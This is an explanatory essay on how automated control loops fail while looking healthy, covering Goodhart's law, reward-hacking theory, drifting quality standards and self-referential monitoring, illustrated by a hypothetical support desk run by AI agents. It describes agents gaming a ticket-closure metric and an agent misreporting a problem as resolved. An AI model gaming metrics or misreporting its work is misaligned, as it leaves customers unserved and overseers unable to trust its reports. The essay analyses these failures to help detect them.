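# Proxy metrics, unchecked reference values, conflicting loops and self-referential monitoring in automated control systems

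## The parts of a control loop and four ways it can look healthy while failing

A control loop repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and most of the regulating equipment in oil refineries and paper mills work this way. Companies now run a good deal of software the same way, using programs that measure waiting times, costs or error rates and adjust other programs to keep those numbers where the owners want them. Some of the adjusted programs are AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision.

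A control loop can hold its measurement at the target while failing to serve its purpose. The measurement may be a poor proxy for that purpose, the target may have drifted unnoticed, two loops may be undoing each other's work, or the owners' monitoring data may come from the same system they are trying to check. These four categories are a working classification, not an established taxonomy. They overlap, and a real failure often involves more than one.

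### What a thermostat controls

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* uses a house heated by a gas furnace to introduce the parts of a control loop. The house is the controlled system, and its room temperature is the output. A sensor in the wall thermostat measures that temperature. The household picks the reference value, or set point, and the controller subtracts the sensor's reading from it to get the error. When the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace, which is the actuator, heats the house. Heat leaking through the walls and roof is the disturbance. In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the set point jumps from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace brings the room to 65°F, then cycles on and off to keep it there.

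A feedback controller can correct for a disturbance without identifying it. The chapter's example is a car with its cruise control set to 65 mph. If the throttle is fixed at the position for a level road, a 1 per cent gradient slows the car by 5 mph. When the controller instead uses the speedometer reading to correct the throttle strongly, with a loop gain of 100, the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. This controller still leaves a small steady error of a little over 0.5 mph, even on a level road.

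Engineers usually remove that remainder with integral action, in which the controller adds up past errors and acts on the running total. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives a short proof that this works. The error is *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the reference value and *y* is the sensor reading, and the control signal contains a term proportional to the sum of *e* over time. In a steady state, the signal and the error are both constant. A constant error other than zero would keep changing the sum, and the signal with it, so the error must be zero. The proof requires that a steady state exists, but not that the system is linear.

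This result concerns the sensor reading, *y*, but the household cares about the true temperature, *x*. If the sensor reads high by some amount *b*, then *y* = *x* + *b*, and a loop with zero error settles at *x* = *r* − *b*, which leaves the room too cold by *b*. The loop cannot detect *b* because it has only one measurement. Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007), in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias*, showed that for systems with one input and one output, a standard arrangement of controllers in the loop cannot bring the true output to the set point when the sensor has a bias and the actuator has an offset, however long the loop runs.

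Better control does not correct a faulty sensor either. The cruise-control calculation treats the speedometer as exact. If the speedometer reads 5 per cent low, the same equations show the car settling at nearly 68 mph on a level road while the dial shows about 64. Raising the gain brings the dial closer to 65, but it also pushes the car's actual speed towards 68.4. The crude controller, which did not use the speedometer, would have held 65 on that road.

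A sensor can also be accurate but in the wrong place. The textbook chapter describes a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire, holding the temperature at exactly 68°F while someone freezes in the study. It also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. A supervisor found him keeping the reading down by holding the thermometer under the cold tap, while the batch was about to explode.

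So even when a loop drives the measured error to zero, its owners are still assuming four things that the measurement doesn't check: the measured quantity tracks the one they care about, the reference value is still right, no other controller is acting on the same system, and whoever monitors the loop can check the result independently of the loop's own signals.

### A support desk run by software agents

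A hypothetical company, whose figures here are invented, uses software agents to run its customer-support desk. The company wants its customers' problems solved but can't measure that directly, so it counts closed tickets, and a scheduling program assigns work to the agents to keep the count up. The number of closed tickets is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

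Three other loops run at the same time. One compares each draft reply with a quality standard, which is its reference value, and sends weak drafts back for rewriting. The second cuts cost, and the third cuts waiting time. The managers monitor the loops on a dashboard that takes its figures from the notes the agents write when they close a ticket.

A support desk scored on the number of tickets it closes can raise its score without solving problems. An agent can send a link to a help page and close the ticket after a day's silence, which takes far less work than solving the problem. If a customer who comes back gets a new ticket number, one unsolved problem can produce three closures, so failing to solve it can raise the score more than solving it would. This is a Goodhart effect, in which the link between a proxy and its goal weakens or reverses when someone optimises the proxy. Several mechanisms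 can produce it, and they call for different remedies.

The quality standard fails more slowly. Suppose experienced staff first set it by rating a few hundred replies, and a program has since updated it every month from the replies that passed. Some slightly weaker replies pass, enter the sample and lower the standard a little, so weaker replies pass the next month. The pass rate stays at 95 per cent because the standard falls with the quality of the replies. The rewriting loop is working perfectly. As Åström and Murray describe, advanced industrial systems are hierarchies in which upper controllers pass set points to lower ones, and a lower controller just tracks the set point it receives. If that set point is wrong, the correction has to come from outside that controller.

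A loop conflict occurs when two loops that both work as designed undo or distort each other's results. This can happen when the cost loop and the waiting-time loop run together. When spending goes over budget, the cost loop shortens the time that an agent may spend on each ticket. Short sessions leave problems unsolved, so customers write in again and the queue grows. The waiting-time loop responds by starting more agents, which raises spending, and the cost loop shortens the sessions again. Each loop treats the other's effects as an outside disturbance, so each log shows only correct responses.

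Monitoring is self-referential when its evidence consists of reports by the monitored system, or of figures derived from those reports. Suppose an agent misreads a billing problem, corrects the wrong invoice and, with no intent to deceive, writes "resolved" in its closing note. The company's dashboard then counts the problem as solved. Having a second agent grade the notes adds no new information about the customer's bill. To learn whether the problem was fixed, somebody has to look up the account or ring the customer.

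Practitioners who write about AI agents have noticed part of this problem. *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding*, an essay from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends that engineers stop reading every log and use a dashboard that alerts them only when a success metric falls below 98 per cent. It also warns that such filters can hide decay in the code, so it advises engineers to inspect the work directly, for instance by manually reviewing three randomly chosen complex code changes each week. The essay argues from management theory and made-up examples, so it shows that practitioners worry about the problem, but not that the weekly review solves it.

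### Failures that do set off an alarm

Control engineers have studied obvious failures, such as the familiar problem of instability, for much longer than hidden ones. If a public-address amplifier is turned up too far, sound from the speakers re-enters the microphone and gets louder with each pass until the system squeals. In an example from Åström and Murray, raising the gain of a simple controller from 1 to 5 cuts its steady error from 0.5 to 0.17 but makes the output swing more, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

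This kind of instability makes the reading swing wider and wider, which sets off an alarm on the size of the error. A crash is also easy to detect, because the readings or the service stops. But each of the four failures at the support desk can happen without changing the measured error, so an alarm on that error can miss them no matter how sensitive the company makes it.

The border is not sharp. Anyone who plotted cost and waiting time on one chart would see one rise as the other falls, but neither loop's task requires that comparison. An unnoticed conflict can also end in a public outage, as in October 2025, when two automated processes at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, interfered with each other and took down a large part of its service.

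### Where Goodhart's and Campbell's laws come from

Concern about proxy metrics predates software agents. Its best-known statement, Goodhart's law, began as a joke about central banking. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England, recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust explained some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

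At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway line, and he said it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people instead quote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997, in a paper on the auditing of British universities that its publisher later put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). The auditors looked less at students' education than at the universities' arrangements for providing it, so they were already assessing a proxy for education.

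Strathern's version is about a measure that stops being a good measure, while Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. In his example, statisticians could still count the money accurately, but the count no longer predicted income. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of the time, and illustrates it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. The sales figures would still be accurate, but they would no longer predict weddings or births.

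Goodhart's version is also more modest ("will tend to") and more useful for the support desk. Closures may have tracked solved problems closely for years while human staff ran the desk and nobody rewarded them for closing tickets. That record is weak evidence of what will happen once a scheduling program starts trying to increase the count. Goodhart's version does not imply that every metric fails as soon as somebody adopts it, though people often read the slogan that way.

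Goodhart's entry also makes a point that the slogan leaves out. Authorities that set a target want to claim they met it, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. By this account, the people reading the dashboard can contribute to the problem.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related idea by studying public programmes. He presented it at a conference in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In the journal reprint of that paper, Campbell (2011) offers two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators. The more weight decisions place on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. He took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

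In one of Campbell's cases, some police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. An officer could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until the crime was solved. Campbell noted that outsiders could hardly check, because no independent record of the complaints existed. The support desk has a similar problem, since its agents write the only notes on what they have solved.

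### What kinds of evidence exist

Campbell relied on anecdotes, and Goodhart on one bad decade in monetary policy. The evidence is now broader but uneven, and different kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

Theory can show that a failure must follow from stated assumptions, as the proof about integral action does, but not how often those assumptions hold in working systems. Controlled experiments can establish cause by comparing agents that are given a score to pursue with agents that are not, though they usually use short artificial tasks where the right answer is known in advance. Testbeds are closer to practice. Engineers run real control programs on a small copy of a system, such as a mobile network, and can measure how one program affects another. Because the engineers choose which programs to run against each other, the results show that a conflict can happen and how bad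 it gets, but give little evidence of how common it is.

Official incident reports describe real systems at full scale, often minute by minute. But people write them because something broke visibly, so a loop that fails while looking healthy may never get one. The hidden failures that do get reported are mostly those that eventually became visible. Field observation of companies and deployed agents can in principle catch the others, but causes are hard to separate outside a laboratory, and much of the data comes from the companies' own records. A study of support desks that counted "resolved" notes would miss the same failures as the managers.

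## Theory: what happens to a goal when a proxy for it is optimised

The support desk's count of closed tickets is a measure (*M*) that stands in for its goal, solved problems (*G*). In theoretical models, when somebody selects, trains or rewards whatever makes *M* large, *G* may keep rising, stall, or fall without limit, depending on the model's assumptions. The result depends largely on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for actions that raise the proxy.

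### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In its basic model, a regulator (here the company) can't see the goal *G*, so it accepts only states of the world in which the proxy *M* reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold raises the optimisation pressure.

The simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart. Here *M* = *G* + *N*, where *N* is normally distributed noise. Suppose the company tries out thousands of agent configurations for a week each and ranks them by a score based on closures. Selecting a high score selects partly for a high *G* and partly for good luck. If the goal and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean zero, the expected goal value of an option that scores *m* is

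E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)).

When both are standard normal, the expected goal value is *m*/2. A configuration that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and the other 2 is luck. One that scores 2 has an expected goal value of 1, so the company still does better on average by picking the higher score, but it should plan for a goal value of 2 rather than 4.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric produces it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call it the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". These remarks are compatible because a Bayesian correction, such as halving every score, makes the forecasts right on average but doesn't remove the noise. The correction changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, as when one configuration handled 20 tickets in its trial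 and another handled 2,000.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes *M* outside the range where anyone observed its relationship with *G*. Sometimes the company's model was too simple because a curve looked like a straight line over the observed range. In other cases the relationship changes at a threshold *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* below it and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. At the support desk, an agent that closes 30 tickets a day is probably quick and competent. If careful work can't close 400, an agent with that count is doing something else, such as sending everyone a link. Demski and Garrabrant consider this mechanism harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Records of agents closing 30 tickets contain almost no information about agents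 closing 400, so shrinking the scores doesn't help, and it makes more sense to investigate an extraordinary score than to reward it.

Causal Goodhart arises when the company's own intervention breaks the link. A firm that uses a wind model to site its windmills can build so many that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. The intervention can act at several points:

- **A shared cause.** Skilled agents both close more tickets and solve more problems. If the company gives every agent the same excellent model, skill stops varying, and the remaining differences in closures mostly reflect which tickets each agent happened to get. Customers are better off, but the count no longer identifies the good agents.
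- **An intermediate step.** Suppose a solved problem leads the customer to click "this helped", and the click closes the ticket. If the company makes "this helped" the default answer after a day, closures rise whether or not anyone solved anything.
- **The metric itself.** A script that closes all old tickets at midnight raises the count directly.

None of this requires a statistical mistake. The company may have understood the old relationship perfectly before its own action changed it.

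Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. Suppose an outside vendor supplies some of the agents and knows that the company will renew whichever contract shows the most closures. The vendor can steer easy password resets towards its own agents before the comparison. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the metric is the company's goal plus an unrelated quantity *X*, and the vendor favours states in which *X* and the vendor's goal are both high. When the company selects for a high metric, it unknowingly selects for the vendor's goal too.

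An incentive can also create the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Formally, the agent changes a cause of the metric that was constant when the regulator designed the scheme. At the support desk, each problem used to produce one ticket, but that number may rise if the company pays the vendor for each ticket closed.

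These categories overlap. Three of them describe how the proxy diverges from the goal, while the adversarial one describes who is acting, and an adversary works through one of the other three mechanisms. The adversarial category is still useful because an adversary can respond to any fix the company makes.

### When rare errors are large

The worked example used normal noise, in which very large errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when such errors are more common. It again writes the score as the goal plus a discrepancy, keeps only the top fraction of options by score, and calculates the correlation between score and goal within that group as the fraction shrinks.

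If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero extremely slowly but stays positive. If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. In a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability density by a fixed factor, so huge errors remain possible. Among the very top options, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal if the discrepancy has the thinner tail, but becomes negatively correlated with the goal if the discrepancy has the thicker one.

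The negative correlation comes from how far errors overshoot a threshold. To score at least *m*, an option with goal value *g* needs an error of at least *m* − *g*, so poor options need larger errors. Suppose the density of errors falls as the power β of their size. Errors that exceed *x* then do so by *x*/(β − 2) on average, so the overshoot grows with the error required. For example, suppose β = 5, goal values lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 7. Worthless options need an error of at least 7 to pass, and those that pass score about 9.33 on average. Perfect options need an error of at least 6, and those that pass score 9 on average, so among the options that pass, worse ones tend to score higher.

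With exponential errors, the expected overshoot is the same at every threshold, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further information about a bounded goal. With normal errors, the expected overshoot shrinks as the error needed to reach the threshold grows, which favours the better options.

If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy does at least as well on average as choosing at random, even when the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. This is because a better option can pass the same cutoff with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to be selected. Extreme selection can still be much worse than moderate selection. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law errors, the expected goal rose at first, then fell sharply as selection tightened, and ended at the average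 for no selection.

That protection disappears when the error's distribution depends on the goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every goal value, but a thicker tail where the goal value is worse. As selection tightens, the expected goal value falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens when the goal and the error are dependent. If they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the result is basically the same as under independence. The correlation between proxy and goal fades among top scores, but the expected goal keeps rising. The paper calls this case benign. In its other example, the goal can't fall below zero, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Tighter selection then drives the expected goal to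 zero, and does so faster when the errors have a thinner tail. The effect of optimising the proxy therefore depends on how the errors and the goal are related, as well as on the thickness of the tail.

The support desk has the harmful kind of dependence if returning customers get new ticket numbers, because the ticket count then overstates the agents' work most where the service is worst.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If score and goal have an overall correlation of ρ, the smallest fraction of options one can safely keep is √(1/ρ² − 1). That is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14 per cent at 0.99. Safely picking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But this isn't a general law. In one of their examples with a power-law goal, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 256, but the negative correlation appeared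 only around the top one in four million. A company would need data on extreme errors to know which case applies, and such errors are rare in any ordinary sample.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a designer choosing among 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a test that underestimated how far a user's tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call good, but the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score available was 56,539. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling evidence about practice, which seems fair for a model with one simulated user and a deliberately faulty test.

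### What a perfectly safe proxy would require

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a designer could choose a proxy that is safe however strongly it is optimised. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the program receives.

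A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot makes a definite choice about each room. A proxy that counts the rooms equally is also safe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy fails, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the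 kitchen, though they are worth only 2.5.

The safe cases depend on restricting what the robot can do. Suppose the proxy again ignores the kitchen, but the robot may now toss a coin to decide whether to clean. Cleaning only the attic, and only on heads, earns an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5 each. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy ranks these two policies the wrong way round, so it is hackable.

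Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every policy is available, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy gives the program nothing to improve. In the proof, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a single direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and randomised policies make that change available. The result also holds among policies that already do well on the proxy.

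This standard is demanding because a single bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no training process would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They also prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not estimate how often a proxy does harm.

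Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition that is closer to what an owner would worry about. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. At the support desk, the base policy would be the way staff worked before anyone rewarded closures. This standard is easier to meet, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that its corrected proxies meet it under the paper's assumptions.

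### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Optimising even a hackable proxy often helps the true goal for a while before it starts to harm it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this reversal geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy roughly along the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest.

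If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy raises both while the policy moves through the interior of the polytope. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go further in the proxy's direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

An invented version of the support desk shows the same geometry in two dimensions. Let *x* be the hours of careful work per day, up to 10, with two tickets solved and closed per hour. Let *y* be the number of tickets closed by only sending a link, up to 20, which takes no time but annoys the customer. The closure count is 2*x* + *y*, and the value to the company is 2*x* − *y*. Starting from zero, the steepest route for the count adds two hours of careful work for every link until *x* reaches its limit at *x* = 10 and *y* = 5, where the count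 is 25 and the value is 15. After that, only more links can raise the count. At *y* = 20, the count is 40 and the value is back to zero.

As optimisation pressure increases, the policy moves along more faces, and the true reward could fall each time the policy changes direction. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

To see how often the reversal occurs, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. That figure depends on the mixture of environments and proxies they chose, so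 it isn't an estimate of how often the reversal occurs in working systems, but it shows that the reversal can occur without specially constructed examples. Karwowski and colleagues also cite Gao and others, who found the same curve in language models.

The proposed remedy is to stop training early. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within that angle would start to fall.

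In the support-desk example, the angle θ is about 53 degrees, so sin θ is about 0.8. The proxy vector (2, 1) has length √5, so the stopping threshold is 0.8 × √5, or about 1.79 closures per unit of distance. The first stretch gains about 2.24 closures per unit of distance, so training continues. The second gains only 1, so training stops at the corner, where the value peaks for that route.

The rule can end training too early because it guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, even though many of them would have kept rising. If customers found the links mildly useful, and the value were 2*x* + *y*/2, training would stop at the same corner with a value of 22.5 instead of continuing to 30. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

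It also depends on a good estimate of θ. If the company believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.76, and training would continue until the value reached zero. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which requires some of the measurement that the proxy was meant to replace.

### Two systems that adapt to each other

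Most of these models assume that selection acts on a fixed relationship between proxy and goal. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that this relationship tends to get worse, because any use of an imperfect proxy for incentives or selection creates pressure that makes the proxy a poorer approximation of the goal. They call the result proxy failure, look for it in neuroscience, economics and ecology, and note that it is often only partial.

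In control theory terms, a controller acts on a target system and receives information about it through a signal. In proxy failure, the target changes in response to the controller in ways that improve the signal. This differs from a simple signal fault, such as a thermometer that reads five degrees high. The controller and the target are then two adaptive systems linked by one number. The company adjusts its scheduling and payments to the closure count, and the agents' behaviour adjusts to what the company rewards. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a training process that keeps whatever scored well last month is enough to produce it.

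On this view, whether a loop has failed depends on whose goal you consider. For a vendor paid per closed ticket, splitting one complaint into three tickets is successful control. To check whose goal a loop serves, the company can ask who benefits when the signal improves but the service doesn't.

The idea of two adapting systems fits the cobra effect well, but it doesn't cover every Goodhart effect. In the regressional example nothing adapts, yet the best scorer still does worse on the goal than its score suggested. A general pressure towards failure also doesn't determine how quickly a proxy fails, so a company could use a deteriorating proxy profitably for years.

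### Whether maximising a proxy must end badly

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that, under a plausible condition, maximising a fixed proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The argument builds on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has many features that matter, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources mean that increasing one feature eventually requires reducing another.

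In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature is above its minimum, cutting it slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees some resources. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy isn't yet at its maximum.

Whether that outcome is harmful can depend on where the world started. In Neth's example, the world has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and its true value is *x* + *y*. Resources limit it to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising only the proxy, happiness, ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. This lowers the true value of a world that started at (3, 3) from 6 to 4.25, but raises that of a world that started at (2, 2) from 4 to 4.25.

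Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive harm from a mathematical condition called compactness. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy pushes that feature to its minimum, so the resulting state is worse than the present one.

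The dispute is therefore about whether Actual Balance holds in a given case. The condition is strong because it requires that no other gain can make up for losing the omitted feature. It looks plausible at the support desk, where the closure count omits whether agents fixed the customer's problem. If they fixed nothing, no number of closures would compensate. The condition is less plausible for a proxy that omits only minor things, or for an organisation doing so badly that almost any consistent target would be an improvement. The world that started at (2, 2) is an example of the second case.

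Neth states other limits. The result concerns the long run and gives no rate, so optimising a proxy could still bring large gains beforehand. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Finally, the result concerns maximisation. A thermostat set to 65°F stops heating once the room reaches that temperature, so it does not need every available resource. A scheduler set to keep closures at 30 a day is similar, unless honest work cannot produce 30. The argument does apply to a scheduler set to raise closures as far as possible. These limits rule out the claim that using a proxy is always harmful, but they do little to weaken the case against unlimited maximisation.

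Neth considers replacing the proxy whenever it starts to fail, or stopping the optimisation once things get worse. Stopping requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, not measuring it fully. Even the direction can be hard to determine, because the damage may be delayed or have other causes. Ringing fifty former customers a month would give the support desk a rough idea of it. But a customer who received a link and gave up may not leave until the contract comes up for renewal, and by then the closure count could have been rising for a year.

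## Theory: reference values that drift because nothing checks them

Even if the support desk could measure perfectly how well each reply solves the customer's problem, the company would still have to set a standard for how good a reply must be. The loop that sends weak drafts back for rewriting can't determine that standard, because it uses the standard only to calculate an error, the difference between the standard and a draft's score. The error is 2 whether a draft scores 68 against a standard of 70 or 88 against a standard of 90, so no amount of error data can show whether the standard is right.

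### Single-loop and double-loop learning

In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, the Harvard organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1991) distinguishes correcting an error from questioning the target. His example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also question the setting ("Why am I set at 68 degrees?") and look for one that kept the room warm at a lower cost. It would need information that an ordinary thermostat lacks, such as the price of gas and some measure of the household's comfort.

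A target can drift even when people question it. Argyris describes a consulting team whose manager thought it had delivered less than the firm had promised a client. When asked what they could have done better, the team members blamed the client and their own managers, and the best suggestion any of them offered was to "promise less". Argyris uses the story to illustrate defensive reasoning, but it also shows people lowering a target to fit their results.

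The support desk's program does something similar when it recalculates the quality standard every month from the replies that passed. This second loop adjusts the target of the first, but it uses the desk's own output as evidence. Double-loop learning in Argyris's sense would need evidence of whether the standard serves its purpose, such as whether customers could follow the replies.

### How goals erode

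System dynamics, a field Jay Forrester founded, uses simulation to study feedback in companies and other organisations. Researchers in the field usually call the reference value a goal. Kim explains in *Systems Archetypes at a Glance* that an organisation can close the gap between its goal and its performance by improving performance or lowering the goal, and that it often lowers the goal so gradually that performance drifts down too.

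The systems analyst Donella Meadows (1991) called this pattern "drift to low performance" in a newspaper column. One of her examples was the US federal budget deficit. She recalled that a $100 billion deficit would once have been shameful enough to topple an administration, but by 1991 the deficit was heading past $300 billion and people hardly mentioned it. This example is anecdotal, and economic growth and inflation would account for some of the change in attitude. Her book *Thinking in Systems*, which also calls the pattern "eroding goals", explains the mechanism more clearly. People remember bad results better than good ones, so they think performance is worse than it is and let the goal slip towards that impression. The lower goal leaves a smaller gap to correct, so people make less effort and performance falls further. Because the decline is gradual, people forget how good performance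 used to be and don't respond as they would to a sudden collapse.

Forrester had built a version of this into a model of a growing manufacturer, based on a case study of an electronics company. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, sets out its equations. The company orders more production capacity when delivery delays exceed a goal, which is a weighted average of a fixed management target and the delays the company has become used to. In one simulation, Morecroft put all the weight on past delays and made managers more reluctant to expand. Customers were waiting four months at the start, twice the initial goal. Capacity grew for 18 months, then growth faltered. Capacity and marketing staff eventually declined, although the market had no built-in limit. Because Morecroft made both changes in the same run, the results don't show how much of the decline came from the eroding goal.

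### A worked model of drift

A model with two equations isolates the effect. Let *P* be the average quality of the support desk's replies on a 100-point scale, and let *G* be the standard. Rewriting moves *P* towards *G* with a time constant *b*, which means that, with a fixed standard and no other influence, about 63 per cent of the gap would close in *b* weeks. Quality also suffers a steady loss of *d* points a week, perhaps because the company's products change and the agents' knowledge goes out of date. Meanwhile, the monthly update moves *G* towards *P* with a time constant *a*:

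rate of change of *P* = (*G* − *P*)/*b* − *d*

rate of change of *G* = (*P* − *G*)/*a*

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the rate of change of the gap, *G* − *P*, which is *d* minus the gap times (1/*a* + 1/*b*). The gap therefore settles at

*d* × *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The standard keeps falling as long as there is a gap, at a rate equal to the gap divided by *a*. Once the gap is constant, quality falls at the same rate:

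*d* × *b* / (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 8 weeks, *b* = 2 weeks and *d* = 1 point a week, the gap settles at 1.6 points, and the standard and quality then both fall by 0.2 points a week, or about 10 points a year. If both start at 80, the standard is about 70 and the quality about 68 after a year.

With a fixed standard, the gap settles at *d* × *b*, or 2 points, and quality stays at 78. The drifting desk therefore has a smaller gap than the stable one. An alarm set to sound when the gap exceeds 1.8 points would go off at the stable desk but not at the drifting one, where quality is falling.

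The fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*), here a fifth, is the share of the weekly loss that turns into lasting decline. If the company updated the standard faster, with *a* = 2 weeks, the gap would shrink to 1 point, which would look like an improvement, but the decline would speed up to 26 points a year.

The standard falls steadily only while the gap persists. If the rewriting loop used integral action, it would keep increasing its effort until it cancelled the loss. The gap would then close and the standard would stop falling, though below its starting level. Each further increase in the loss would lower the standard again.

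The bias that Meadows describes can cause drift even without a steady loss. Suppose *d* is zero and rewriting responds to actual quality, but the company updates the standard from a memory that runs 1 point too low. Quality and the standard then both fall by 1/(*a* + *b*), or 0.1 points a week. Quality stays 0.2 points above the standard as they fall, so managers would see the desk beat its target every week.

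The two remedies in *Thinking in Systems* are to keep the standard absolute and to set goals by the best past results instead of the worst. In the worked model, with the weekly loss restored, the second remedy reverses the decline only if the chosen results are more than *d* × *b*, or 2 points, better than ordinary performance. With a smaller margin, the standard still falls, but more slowly.

### Alert thresholds learned from recent data

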